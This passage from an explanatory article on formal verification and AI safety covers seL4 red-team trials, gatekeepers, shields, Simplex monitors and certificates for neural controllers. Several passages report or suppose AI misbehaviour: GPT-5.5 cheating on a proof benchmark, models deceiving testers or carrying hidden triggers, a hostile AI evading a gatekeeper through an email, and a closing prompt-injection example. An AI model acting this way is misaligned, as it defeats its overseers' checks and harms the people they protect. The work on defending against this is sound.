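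In a later, more informative test, the engineers put seL4, the verified operating system core described earlier, on the quadcopter and on a Boeing helicopter. seL4's proof shows that its C code behaves as specified, and its developers also proved that it can keep programs in separate compartments from interfering with one another. One compartment held the verified security-critical code, including all the code for communicating with the ground station, and the other ran ordinary Linux with a camera program. Flight control ran on a separate processor. This time the Red Team started with full control of the Linux side. In one trial, they attacked from there while the quadcopter was flying. They destroyed the camera program, but the flight controls kept working because the small verified part of the software protected the vehicle from the unverified part.

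DARPA assumed the hardware was correct and didn't allow physical attacks. An attacker could still have jammed the radio, since the proofs covered only messages that arrived.

CompCert's proof covers a different property, that the machine-level code it produces behaves the same way as the original C program. The compiler tests described earlier found bugs only outside its verified parts, and Fisher and colleagues trace some of them to CompCert's description of the hardware. The tradeoff was that programs compiled with CompCert ran about 12% slower than those compiled with the standard compiler gcc at a common setting.

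In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca and colleagues (2017) looked for similar weaknesses in distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network. They tested and reviewed three systems that had proofs and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave wrong results. The bugs came from false assumptions, mostly at points where verified code met unverified code.

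lean-zip, the file-compression program whose test runs came up earlier, also failed at an edge like this. According to the post on kirancodes.me, a 156-byte file could crash its unverified file reader by claiming to contain several exabytes of data, because the program then asked for that much memory.

### The cost of a proof

The main obstacle to verification has been labour. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C, which took two person-years to design and write. The proof took another 11 person-years, or roughly one working day for every four lines. The seL4 developers spent nine more on tools and methods. The table compares figures from Fisher and colleagues with those for GPT-5.5 in Vero.

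| System | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Proof lines per line of code | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 10,000 | 480,000 | 48 | 13 person-years for code and proof |
| SHA-256/HMAC (cryptographic functions) | 407 | 14,400 | 35 | not given |
| certiKOS (a hypervisor, which runs several operating systems on one machine) | 2,000 | 18,500 | 9 | 1 person-year |
| GPT-5.5 in Vero, median repository | 65 | 1,077 | 17 | up to 90 minutes |

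AI hasn't removed the need for long proofs, since the median repository in Vero still had about 17 lines of proof for each line of code. It reduces the human work by writing the proofs itself, and it writes them faster. But the comparison with seL4 makes the AI look better than it should, because GPT-5.5 worked on much smaller programs, left some repositories unfinished and was given its specifications. seL4's developers had to write their own, and Fisher and colleagues note that it is hard even to say concisely what a correct operating system core should do.

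Making proofs easier to produce also won't remove the work of deciding what to prove. Fisher and her co-authors advise verifying only the software that other programs depend on, such as operating system cores and compilers. If a model can produce a thousand lines of proof in an hour, engineers can verify more software than that, but someone still has to read each specification and check what it leaves out.

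### A proof about the program, not the model

A model can supply a correct proof and still leave a weakness in any behaviour that the specification doesn't cover. De Moura imagines an AI rewriting the software that encrypts web traffic. The new version passes every test, but its running time varies slightly with the secret key, so an attacker who measures the time can learn about the key. A proof that the program encrypts and decrypts correctly would not reveal this flaw, whether the model introduced it by accident or on purpose. Trying to prove that the program always takes the same time would expose it.

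A valid proof is also weak evidence of how the model will behave on its next task. In Vero, GPT-5.5 gave acceptable proofs for most specifications, but the benchmark's grader rejected its attempts at 14% of the remaining ones as cheating. The checks protected the results but did not make the model more honest, and they have to run again for every new program and every change to an old one.

None of this guarantees how an agent will behave later, which was the aim of the early plan. Verified code can still limit the harm from an AI's mistakes or bad intentions, as the separate compartments did on the quadcopter. But when an AI agent sends a payment or opens a valve, it acts directly on the world, and a proof about software it wrote earlier doesn't establish that the action is safe.

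## Checking an AI's actions against an explicit model of the world

Suppose an AI system controls the pump from the first section, and the pump fills a tank in a hospital basement. The one-line program keeps the flow setting between 0 and 10 litres a minute. But whether a setting of 8 floods the basement depends on how full the tank is, how much water people upstairs are using and whether the outlet pipe is blocked.

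Nobody can state a property such as "no one is harmed" using only an AI's inputs and outputs. An AI that controls a pump, for example, receives a sensor reading and sends out a pump setting, and neither is a measure of harm. To connect the setting to a flooded basement, someone has to write down how it changes the water level. A world model is an explicit mathematical description of how a system's actions affect its surroundings.

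Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, made the same argument in a research plan for ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. He accepted that some useful properties concern only inputs and outputs, such as whether a network's answer stays the same when its input changes slightly. Physical safety isn't one of them, because it depends on what happens in the environment.

### A model, a specification and a verifier

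In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues published a position paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which gave a common name to several research programmes. In their definition, a guaranteed safe AI system comes with a high-assurance, quantitative safety guarantee that depends on three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI affects the outside world.
- The safety specification describes mathematically which of those effects are acceptable.
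- The verifier produces a certificate, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification in the world the model describes.

Two of the paper's co-authors, Nora Ammann and Ben Goldhaber, discussed it in The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI?*. Goldhaber gave the example of an AI that plans the operation of power infrastructure, where the guarantee might be that its plans have a one-in-a-million chance of going outside agreed limits. Ammann compared the aim with the history of bridges. She said that about a quarter of bridges in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. Engineers can now, by her account, give a small, precise probability that a particular bridge will fail under a stated load.

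Ammann gave two reasons why tests alone can't provide such a number for AI. An AI might behave well in tests and badly afterwards, because it is deceiving its testers or because someone planted a hidden trigger. A powerful AI will also change the world it acts in, so it may later face conditions unlike any in the tests. Dalrymple wanted a bound on the probability of harm for every starting condition in an infinite family, instead of an average over a finite list of test questions.

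### Scales for the three parts

The position paper ranks ways of building each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The scale for world models runs from 0 to 5. The right-hand column applies each level to the hospital tank.

| Level | World model | For the tank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None is written down | The AI has seen only examples of good pump settings |
| 1 | A trained simulator that people can't read | A network predicts the water level from past records |
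| 2 | A trained system that generates cause-and-effect models, which people test by checking that it takes established human-made models seriously | The system gives enough weight to the equations plumbers already use |
| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | Engineers have read and approved every equation |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of fundamental physics | The equations provably follow from the laws of fluid motion |
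| 5 | No particular model, because the property must hold in every possible world | Not achievable for a flood, which depends on how water behaves |

The levels differ mainly in who can inspect the model and what justifies trusting it. They don't measure accuracy. A level 1 simulator could predict the tank's behavior better than carelessly written equations at level 3, but nobody could read the simulator to find out where it would fail.

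The scale for safety specifications runs from 0, where there is none, to 7, where the specification captures everything people might want in every context. The levels in between include networks trained to predict what people would approve of, and rules that people have written or audited. The rule "the tank never overflows" is easy to audit, but an AI could satisfy it by never turning the pump on.

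The verifier's scale runs from 0, which means no quantitative guarantee, to 10, which means formal proof. The low levels consist of testing. Higher levels include estimates that would become exact with unlimited computing time and bounds that hold after a limited time.

A system at level 0 on any scale can't offer the kind of guarantee the paper defines, because it lacks one of the three parts. A high score for one part can't make up for a low score for another. If a network has learned the wrong effect of a blocked pipe, a proof about its predictions is weak evidence of what will happen in the basement. Testing a set of examples doesn't provide this kind of guarantee either. A follow-up essay, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, contrasts the whole family of approaches with the current practice of finding unsafe behaviour and patching it.

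### One decision at the gatekeeper

A gatekeeper is a component that lets an AI's action or plan through only if it has been verified against the world model. For the tank, the model can be a single equation:

`level next minute = level now + pump flow − outflow`

The outflow ranges from 2 to 6 litres a minute, depending on how much water people use. In the model, the sensor is also accurate to within 1 litre. Under the specification, the level must never exceed 100 litres. Suppose the sensor reads 70.

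1. The AI proposes running the pump at 8 litres a minute for four minutes. It attaches a certificate, which is a list of upper limits on the water level at the start and after each minute: 71, 77, 83, 89 and 95.
2. The verifier checks that 71 covers the sensor reading plus its possible error. It then checks that each later limit is at least the previous one plus 8 minus 2, since the level rises fastest when the outflow is lowest. Finally, it checks that no limit exceeds 100.
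3. The verifier confirms that a backup could take over at any point. Here the backup turns the pump off, and the model implies that the level then falls by at least 2 litres a minute.
4. All the checks succeed, so the gatekeeper runs the plan.

If the AI proposes five minutes instead, the last limit is 101, so the gatekeeper refuses the plan. The backup takes over unless the AI proposes an acceptable plan in time.

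Dalrymple describes a version that repeats the check before every action. The verifier must show that, after the action, the backup will still very probably be able to return the system to a safe state. If the verifier can't show this, or runs out of time, the backup takes over at once. The previous check has already shown that the backup will very probably work. The argument for the whole run is therefore an induction, in which the system starts in a recoverable state and every approved action leaves it in another.

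Finding a backup is easy for the tank because turning off the pump is safe for a while. An aircraft can't switch off its engines, so its backup might have to be a simple autopilot that holds the plane level. Somebody would have to prove that this autopilot works in every state from which it might take over.

Many real systems involve chance, so their certificates have to bound the probability of reaching an unsafe state. One method gives every state a danger score that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and on average doesn't rise from one step to the next. Mathematicians call such a score a supermartingale. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then no higher than the starting score. If that score is 0.0001, the chance is at most 1 in 10,000, because a higher chance would push the average score above 0.0001. The checker only has to confirm that the score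 meets these conditions, without tracing every possible future.

### The AI can stay opaque

As with proof-carrying code, the verifier didn't have to examine the producer, which here is the AI. It checked a list of five numbers, and the result for that list would have been the same even if the AI had been selecting actions to flood the basement. Necula's policy covered what a program does to a computer's memory, while the gatekeeper's specification covers what happens to a physical tank.

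The AI still chooses among all the plans that pass, so a hostile AI could pick one that does damage the specification doesn't rule out, such as wearing out the pump by switching it on and off. The gatekeeper must also control every way the AI can act. If the AI can send an email asking the caretaker to open a valve, the proof about the pump doesn't cover what happens next.

Opacity becomes a problem if the plan contains a neural network. Suppose the AI proposes letting a small trained network control the pump for the next year. The certificate then has to cover the settings the network would choose for every possible sequence of readings, so the verifier has to reason about the network's weights. Dalrymple therefore wanted to train controllers to be easy to verify.

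A gatekeeper's proof shows that the outcome of a plan or controller acting within a modelled environment will meet the specification, perhaps with a stated probability. This guarantee depends on the model and sensors being right, the equipment carrying out the approved commands, and the AI being unable to bypass the gatekeeper. A proof checker tests the proof certificate. Dalrymple wanted the checker itself to be proved correct and people to audit the model and the specification.

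### How quickly model errors add up

Something might block the outlet pipe while the plan the gatekeeper approved is running. The outflow would then drop to zero, which is outside the modelled range. If the tank held 70 litres, four minutes of inflow at 8 litres a minute would bring the total to 102 litres, and the tank would overflow even though every step of the proof was valid.

The position paper's framework offers a simple way to account for such errors. Let ε be the highest chance that the model is wrong at any one step, given that it has been right so far. The chance that it is right at the first step is at least 1 − ε, the chance that it is right at the first two is at least (1 − ε)², and so on. If a plan is proved safe for n steps under the model, then

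`probability that the plan is safe ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ`

Suppose the gatekeeper makes one decision a minute, which is about 10,000 steps a week. If ε is 1 in 10,000, the formula guarantees only a 0.37 probability of staying safe for the week. If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability is 0.99 for a week but only about 0.59 for a year.

These figures are lower limits, not predictions, because a model can be slightly wrong without causing harm. For example, if the outflow fell to 1.9 litres a minute, the four-minute plan would still leave the tank well below its limit. But nobody can rely on an error being harmless without an argument about which errors matter, and that argument would itself improve the model.

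The definition of ε also requires the limit to hold at every step, whatever has happened before. If engineers know only that each step, taken by itself, has at most an ε chance of error, they can guarantee a probability of no more than 1 − nε that all n steps are free of error. For 10,000 steps and an ε of 1 in 10,000, this is zero.

ε measures how well the mathematics matches the world, so it has to come from observation, not proof. If the model makes no errors in N independent trials, statisticians can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/N. To show that ε is below one in a million, the hospital would need about three million minutes without an error, which is nearly six years. Even that is optimistic, because successive minutes aren't independent. A pipe that is clear now will probably be clear a minute later, so a long record without errors contains much less evidence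 than its length suggests. The record also describes how people ran the pump, and the AI may run it differently.

Engineers can sometimes lower ε by making the model more cautious. If the model allows any outflow from 0 to 6 litres a minute, a blocked pipe no longer contradicts it. But the level could then rise by 8 litres each minute, so the gatekeeper would approve only three minutes of pumping instead of four. If the model allowed for every conceivable fault, the gatekeeper might never approve any pumping.

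### Bengio's bounds on harm

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks and a co-author of the position paper, proposed dealing with this uncertainty by considering many models at once. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), he and his colleagues start with a collection of theories about how the world works. They assign each theory a prior probability, which is its credence before any evidence comes in. As data arrive, credence shifts toward the theories that predicted the data well.

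Suppose three theories about a proposed action remain.

| Theory | Credence | Chance of harm if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 1% |
| C | 1% | 50% |

The average chance of harm, weighted by credence, is 0.68%, so a gatekeeper that allowed anything below 1% would let the action through. But if C is the true theory, the chance of harm is 50%. Bengio and his colleagues wanted a limit that holds under the true theory, without knowing which theory that is.

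They could get one because evidence rarely counts heavily against the true theory. If the true theory is in the collection with a prior probability w, the chance that its credence ever falls below δ × w is at most δ, for any δ between 0 and 1. A gatekeeper can therefore ignore theories whose credence has fallen below that threshold and use the highest chance of harm among the rest. With w = 10% and δ = 5%, the threshold is 0.5%. Theory C is above it, so the gatekeeper must use a 50% chance of harm and refuse the action. More data might later lower C's credence below the threshold.

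The bound can be much too cautious. A single theory that predicts harm is enough to block an action, even if it has only a little credence, so the gatekeeper might block nearly everything early on, when evidence is scarce. The proof also holds only if the true theory is in the collection and the credences are exact. Exact credences are impossible to calculate for any rich set of theories, so a real system would approximate them with a neural network, and the theorem doesn't cover the network's errors.

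*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) builds on this idea in a larger proposal called Scientist AI. One part of the system generates theories to explain observations, and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Its developers would train it to explain the world without giving it goals to pursue there. It could then check a separate AI agent's proposed actions by estimating the chance that each would cause harm and blocking any for which that chance exceeds a threshold. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop Scientist AI.

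Scientist AI would cover far more of the world than any hand-written set of equations, but its probabilities would come from a trained system whose accuracy people would have to establish mostly by means other than proof. Scientist AI resembles level 2 on the scale for world models, where people can test the system that generates the theories but haven't audited every theory it uses.

### Dalrymple's plan for auditable models

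Dalrymple wanted experts to be able to read the model, and he planned to use AI to help write it. Adapted versions of existing AI systems would read scientific papers and data and propose small changes to the model and the specification. People would review each change, much as programmers review changes to software. He wanted to limit these modelling assistants to roughly human ability, but the AI that searched for proofs could be far more capable, since a simple program would check its proofs.

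The modelling language would have to handle two kinds of uncertainty. A sensor may fail at a known rate, which engineers can describe with a probability. In other cases, they may know only that demand for water lies between 2 and 6 litres a minute, and not how likely each value is. A guarantee then has to hold for every value in the range.

As an example of a specification, Dalrymple wrote a formula that amounts to this:

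`P(someone is harmed with the AI in control but would not be if the AI did nothing) < 10⁻⁴`

To evaluate it, the verifier compares two runs of the world model that share the same weather, equipment faults and all other unknowns. The AI is in control in one run and does nothing in the other. If a storm floods the basement in both, the AI isn't to blame. No sensor could measure this probability directly, because only one of the two histories happens, so the formula needs a world model even if engineers can observe everything in the building.

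The formula leaves some serious matters open. It treats a future with one victim the same as a future with a million. It doesn't count people the AI could have saved but didn't, because they would also have been harmed if it had done nothing. Somebody also has to define "harmed" in terms of the quantities the model tracks. In the tank example, a person might count as harmed if they are standing in a room with a live electrical socket and water above a certain depth.

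The bound of 10⁻⁴ also applies only inside the model. If ε is one in a million, model errors over 10,000 steps could add almost one percentage point to the chance of harm, about a hundred times the bound. Tightening the formula further would achieve almost nothing without better evidence for the model.

Dalrymple therefore restricted the first applications to problems where scientists already agree on how the system works, where small differences in starting conditions don't greatly change the outcome, and where the main difficulty is the number of interacting parts. His candidates included balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains and planning clinical trials. He hoped to show an AI outperforming existing operations, with a guarantee, in at least one such field by the end of the programme. The programme has since shifted its focus to mathematical tools and cybersecurity, according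 to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page.

### Hardware that demands a proof

A gatekeeper protects people only from AI systems whose owners choose to use one. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, wanted to remove that choice by building the check into hardware. Their "provably compliant hardware" acts only after verifying that the action meets a formal specification. A graphics processor of this kind would run only proof-carrying code.

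They called the rules for such a device a provable contract. Higher-level contracts would control who may change lower-level ones, for example by requiring a vote. They wanted to protect nuclear weapons and biological laboratories first, and then the processors that run AI and the factories that make them.

Their main example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, has a laboratory make it and spreads it with drones. In their proposal, the design software would not release a virus without a proof that it was safe for humans, the synthesis machine would not make it, and the drones would not fly. An attacker would have to defeat all of these checks. The approach would work even against people who had removed all the safeguards from a downloaded AI model, as long as they needed compliant machines to run it or to carry out its plans.

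Dalrymple wanted to train neural networks that a verifier could handle, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro expected that the most powerful AI systems in use would generally not be neural networks, because the inside of a language model looks too messy to verify. Networks would discover useful knowledge and methods, and other AI tools would turn these into ordinary code with a proof attached. They called the eventual result proof-carrying AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking).

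Their examples differ greatly in how much of the world must be modeled. To check that a program carries an approved digital signature, a processor needs only the program and the signature. Checking the claim "This molecule is safe for humans" requires a far more detailed model of human biology than anyone has. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that breaking a provable contract would be physically impossible, but that holds only if the chip behaves as its designers described while someone with a laboratory is trying to tamper with it.

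Their title calls proof "the only path" to controllable AGI. They argue that if no proof of safety exists, a malicious AGI will very probably find a weakness and exploit it. This is a reason for caution but not a theorem, since a safe system may lack a proof because people's tools or models are too limited.

### Starting from the whole system

Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry studied the narrower question of how to verify machines, such as cars, that already contain neural networks. In *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which grew out of their 2016 paper, they advised engineers to start by specifying the whole system rather than the network.

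Their example is a car that brakes automatically, using a network to recognise obstacles in camera images. Nobody can formally specify that the network must recognise every pedestrian, because that would take a formula over pixels that picks out all pedestrians and nothing else. It is much easier to specify that the car must always keep at least a minimum distance from any obstacle.

Engineers can then work backwards to what the network has to do. Suppose the car travels at 20 metres a second, brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and takes half a second to react. It covers 10 metres while reacting and another 25 while braking. For the car to stop 2 metres short of a stationary obstacle, the network has to recognise the obstacle from at least 37 metres away. A network that misses a parked van at 200 metres, or classifies a lorry as a bus, still meets this requirement if it recognises the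 vehicle as an obstacle by the time the car is 37 metres away.

The 37-metre figure depends on the world model as well as the specification. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, the distance grows to 62 metres. If the model covers only dry roads, a network can be proved safe even if it recognises obstacles too late in the rain.

This method makes a vague requirement for a network precise, but it can't prove that the network meets the requirement, because the requirement refers to obstacles in the world and the network receives pixels. Seshia and his colleagues therefore recommended searching simulated scenes for failures that would make the whole car violate its specification. They also recommended checking at run time that the assumptions behind a proof still hold, so that the car can switch to a simpler, safer controller when they don't.

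## Enforcing a proved rule while the system runs

A car that hands control to a simpler, safer controller when something goes wrong follows a design that engineers have used since the 1990s, the Simplex architecture. It has three parts:

- An advanced controller does the job as well as it can. It may be a neural network, and nobody has to verify it.
- A backup controller is simple enough to verify, and only has to keep the system safe.
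- A monitor watches the system and the advanced controller's commands, and switches to the backup before it is too late for the backup to work.

The advanced controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system installed less than two years earlier detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

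The monitor can't wait until the system breaks a rule. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. Engineers therefore distinguish the states that obey the rule now from the smaller safe set, where some controller can go on obeying it for ever. To show that a Simplex system is safe, they prove three things:

1. Every state in the safe set obeys the rule.
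2. From any state in the safe set, the backup keeps the system in the set.
3. The monitor switches to the backup whenever the advanced controller's next command could take the system out of the set.

None of these depends on how the advanced controller works, so the proof gets no harder as that controller becomes more complex, and engineers can retrain or replace it without redoing the proof. But Hobbs and colleagues don't intend the method as a substitute for confidence in the advanced controller. A car whose backup keeps braking may avoid every collision but still fail to reach its destination.

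In the traditional Simplex design, the backup keeps control permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lets control return to the neural network and retrains the network while the system runs. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) checks the backup's commands at run time, so the backup doesn't have to be proved safe in advance. In its case study, neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands to groups of simulated F-16s, but the checks provably prevented collisions.

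### A shield for a water tank

Reinforcement learning especially needs this protection because a system that learns by trial and error will try some dangerous actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) proposed computing a "shield" before training. The shield blocks an action only if it could lead to violating the safety rule.

To compute the shield, they treat the problem as a game between the controller and its environment. The environment can make any move the world model allows, and the controller wins if it never breaks the rule. A computer starts with all the states that obey the rule and removes each state where no action is guaranteed to keep the system within the remaining states. It repeats this until there are no more states to remove. The remaining states form the safe set, and the shield allows exactly the actions guaranteed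 to keep the system in that set.

Take a tank that holds 100 units of water. In each step, between 0 and 3 units flow in, and the controller chooses an outflow of 0, 2 or 4. Both flows are steady during the step, and the tank can't go below empty. Otherwise

`next level = level + inflow − outflow`

The controller has no advance information about the inflow, so the shield has to use the worst-case value, 3. The table gives the highest level the tank could reach with that inflow.

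| Level now | Outflow 0 | Outflow 2 | Outflow 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 100, allowed | 98, allowed | 96, allowed |
| 99 | 102, blocked | 100, allowed | 98, allowed |
| 100 | 103, blocked | 101, blocked | 99, allowed |

At 97 the controller may take any action. At 99 it must release some water, and at 100 only one action is allowed.

The tank can never overflow in this model. At most 3 units can flow in, so an outflow of 4 is always allowed when the level is at most 100. The controller therefore always has a permitted action, and every permitted action leaves the level at 100 or below. A tank that starts at or below 100 stays there after any number of steps, even if the controller is a badly trained network or picks actions meant to cause a flood.

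The result depends on the largest outflow being greater than the largest inflow. Suppose the valve could release only 2 units. At 99, releasing 2 units would keep the level within 100 for one step, but the next step could take it to 101. The level could rise by one unit in every step, so even a nearly empty tank might eventually overflow. The computer would remove every level from the safe set, so the engineers would learn before building anything that no controller could guarantee their rule.

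Alshiekh and colleagues used a 100-litre tank whose valve had to stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. Up to 2 litres a second could flow in while it was open. Their shield blocked the valve from opening when the tank held more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. A computer worked out this rule in less than a second from a game with 602 states.

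They tried placing the shield before the learner, where it provides a list of safe actions to choose from, and after the learner, where it replaces the chosen action only if it is unsafe. The second arrangement also works with a network that has finished training. But the shield has to stay on after training, since a learner whose mistakes are always corrected may never learn to avoid them.

In a simulated driving task, the unshielded learner was still crashing into walls at the end of training, while the shielded one learned faster and never crashed. In a submarine video game, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and the learner scored about the same as without it. These tasks had small, well-understood rules. Alshiekh and colleagues say the method's main drawback is that it needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe.

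### When the inflow breaks the model

Suppose the true inflow is 5, just once, when the tank is at 97. The shield has allowed an outflow of 0 because the model's worst case would bring the level to exactly 100. Instead the total reaches 102, and two units spill.

As with the blocked outlet pipe, the proof is still valid, but it covers only inflows from 0 to 3. Alshiekh and colleagues build this condition into the game, where the shield wins as soon as the environment departs from the model.

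A monitor can detect the error by calculating the inflow from the change in level. Here that is 102 − 97 + 0 = 5, which is outside the modelled range. But it can do this only after the step, when the tank has already overflowed. It also needs a gauge that can read above 100. Otherwise, it calculates an inflow of 3 and reports that everything fits the model.

Engineers can't solve the problem by assuming a larger inflow. If 5 units could arrive in every step, the valve's maximum of 4 wouldn't be enough, and the safe set would again be empty. They could instead keep two units in reserve by having the shield treat 98 as the limit. At 97 the controller would then have to release at least 2 units, and the surge would bring the tank to at most 100. This protects against occasional surges if the tank has time to drain back to 98 between them, which is another assumption about the inflow that needs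 evidence.

ModelPlex produces monitors that check whether a real system still behaves like the model in its safety proof. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) illustrates why this check is necessary by pointing out that proving a model of a bouncing ball safe and then renaming the file "car" does not make any car safer.

Engineers first build a model that combines the controller's decisions with the equations of motion, and prove it safe in a proof tool called KeYmaera X. ModelPlex then derives formulas from the model, along with a proof that they are the right ones to check. One formula tests each command before it reaches the motors or valves, and a failure triggers a safe fallback. Another compares successive sensor readings to check whether the physical system has moved as the model allows. Most of the proof is finished in advance, and measurements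 taken while the system runs cover the part that could not be proved beforehand.

An alarm means that the proof no longer applies to the running system, which may still be safe. Platzer's model of a bouncing ball assumes that the ball loses no speed when it bounces, and the proof establishes that it never rises above the height from which it fell. The monitor therefore requires a ball that lands at 4 metres a second to leave the ground at 4 metres a second. A real ball might leave at 3, which would raise an alarm at the first bounce even though the ball still wouldn't rise above its starting height. A better model, in which the ball loses speed when it bounces, would remove the alarm.

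The formulas also assume exact arithmetic, but processors round. A tool called VeriPhy turns the formulas into machine code through a chain of proofs that accounts for the rounding. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors can't observe everything directly. With these additions, the trusted base is unusually small for a machine that moves, but it still includes the sensors. The monitor can't prevent a physical surprise like the surge, so the fallback has to work from whatever state the system is left in.

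### Certificates for neural controllers

A shield is easy to compute for a tank with about a hundred levels. But a spacecraft's position and speed can take any value in a range, so a computer can't list the states one by one. Engineers instead look for a function V that gives each state a number and has a few properties that guarantee safety. The danger score in the previous section was a version of V for systems that involve chance.

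A barrier function gives every unsafe state a value above some threshold, and the proof shows that the system's value can never rise above that threshold. A Lyapunov function is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and falls at every step, so the system settles at the target.

Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, combined the two, to show that a system reaches a goal and avoids unsafe states on the way. They look for a function V and numbers α, β and ε, with α greater than β and ε greater than 0, that meet three conditions:

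1. V is at most β in every starting state.
2. In every state outside the goal where V is at most β, the next step lowers V by at least ε.
3. V is at least α in every unsafe state.

V starts at or below β and keeps falling, so it can't reach α, and the system never enters an unsafe state. If V also has a lowest possible value, it can't fall forever, so the system must reach the goal.

Suppose the tank's controller always sets the outflow to 4 to bring the level down to 50. If the level is measured in whole units, V can be the level itself, with β = 100, α = 101 and ε = 1. The level falls by at least one unit per step, so a full tank reaches 50 within 50 steps.

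For a complicated machine, finding V by hand can be very hard, so researchers train a second neural network to be V. Training only makes the conditions hold on sample states, so a separate program, called a network verifier, has to check them for every state, using the equations of motion and both networks. If it finds a state where a condition fails, the researchers can add that state to the training data, then train and check again. As with a proof from an untrusted author, only the check has to be sound. Some researchers skip the check and rely on large amounts of data, but this gives them no guarantee.

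*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes two main ways to check a certificate. One turns the system, the networks and the conditions into a logical formula or a set of linear constraints for a solver. The other tests a fine grid of states and covers the gaps between them using a limit on how fast the network's output can change. Either can take too long, so the paper proposes checking the certificate while the system runs.

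Mandal and colleagues made the check easier in two ways. They fixed V by hand in the goal and unsafe states, so the third condition holds automatically and the network has less to learn. They also split hard problems into stages, each with its own certificate. With these methods they proved that a neural controller for a simulated spacecraft reaches its docking target and obeys a speed limit on the way.

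### What the tools could prove in 2026

Every year, researchers compare tools that verify machines with neural controllers. The tools take a range of starting states and calculate a region guaranteed to contain every state the machine could reach from them. If the region contains no unsafe states, the rule holds. Like the range-tracking tool in the first section, these tools may fail to confirm a true rule, because the region is usually larger than it needs to be.

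*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four tools and 12 benchmarks, including a car's cruise control, a drone, a robot avoiding an obstacle and a docking spacecraft. Several benchmarks have more than one version, making 23 problems in all.

| Tool | Problems reported | Rule proved | Violation found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 23 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
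| CROWN-Reach | 22 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 17 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

One of CORA's proofs covers a reduced version of the problem. One of immrax's two violations is doubtful because the competition report also describes that rule as verified. At least one tool settled 21 of the 23 problems as originally set.

In the cruise control problem, the car ahead suddenly brakes, and the tools have to show that the car behind keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds. All four tools did so in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds. Their proofs cover a range of starting positions and speeds but only those five seconds of driving, while the argument for the tank's shield has no time limit.

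No tool solved the docking problem. Simulations suggested the controller was safe, but the region CORA calculated grew until it was useless, and JuliaReach could prove the rule only for half the range of starting speeds. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed limit, which depends nonlinearly on the distance to the target. Mandal and colleagues had proved a limit of this kind, but they deliberately kept their networks small and used a trained certificate.

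The other unsolved problem was balancing a pole on a moving cart. The network gives a new command every 0.02 seconds, or 500 in ten seconds, and each one can add a little to the tool's overestimate. CORA found a proof after shrinking the range of each of the four starting quantities to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the original starting states.

All these networks are tiny, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The 12 benchmarks were the same as in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), which covered five tools, and the set of solved problems barely changed in a year. The main progress was in speed. JuliaReach, for example, cut its time on one problem from 40 minutes to 14.

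How engineers train a controller can matter more than the tool they use to verify it. The obstacle problem has two networks of the same size, one trained in the ordinary way and one trained on whole regions of states instead of single points. CORA needed 412 seconds to verify the first and about 2 seconds to verify the second. This supports Dalrymple's idea of training controllers to be easy to verify, at least for small networks.

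Small changes to the model can also reverse a verdict. Most of the tools assume that the network reads its sensors at fixed intervals and holds each command until the next reading, but immrax assumes that the network responds continuously. In a single-pendulum problem, the other three tools proved the rule, but immrax found that the same network violated it. Both verdicts can be right because they apply to different models, so an engineer would have to know which model describes the actual machine.

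Nobody can verify a large vision network in a real car this way, so the Simplex design is still in demand. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it as a practical complement to testing and proof while complete verification remains infeasible.

### Rules for language-model agents

An AI agent that reads email and books meetings has no equation like the tank's, but some rules for it are precise, such as which tools it may use and where it may send particular data. Software outside the model can enforce these rules, much as a shield does.

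These rules matter because of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. Suppose you ask an assistant to send Friday's meeting notes to Bob, and someone has added a line to the notes telling the assistant to send them to a stranger as well. A language model cannot reliably tell your instructions from the added line.

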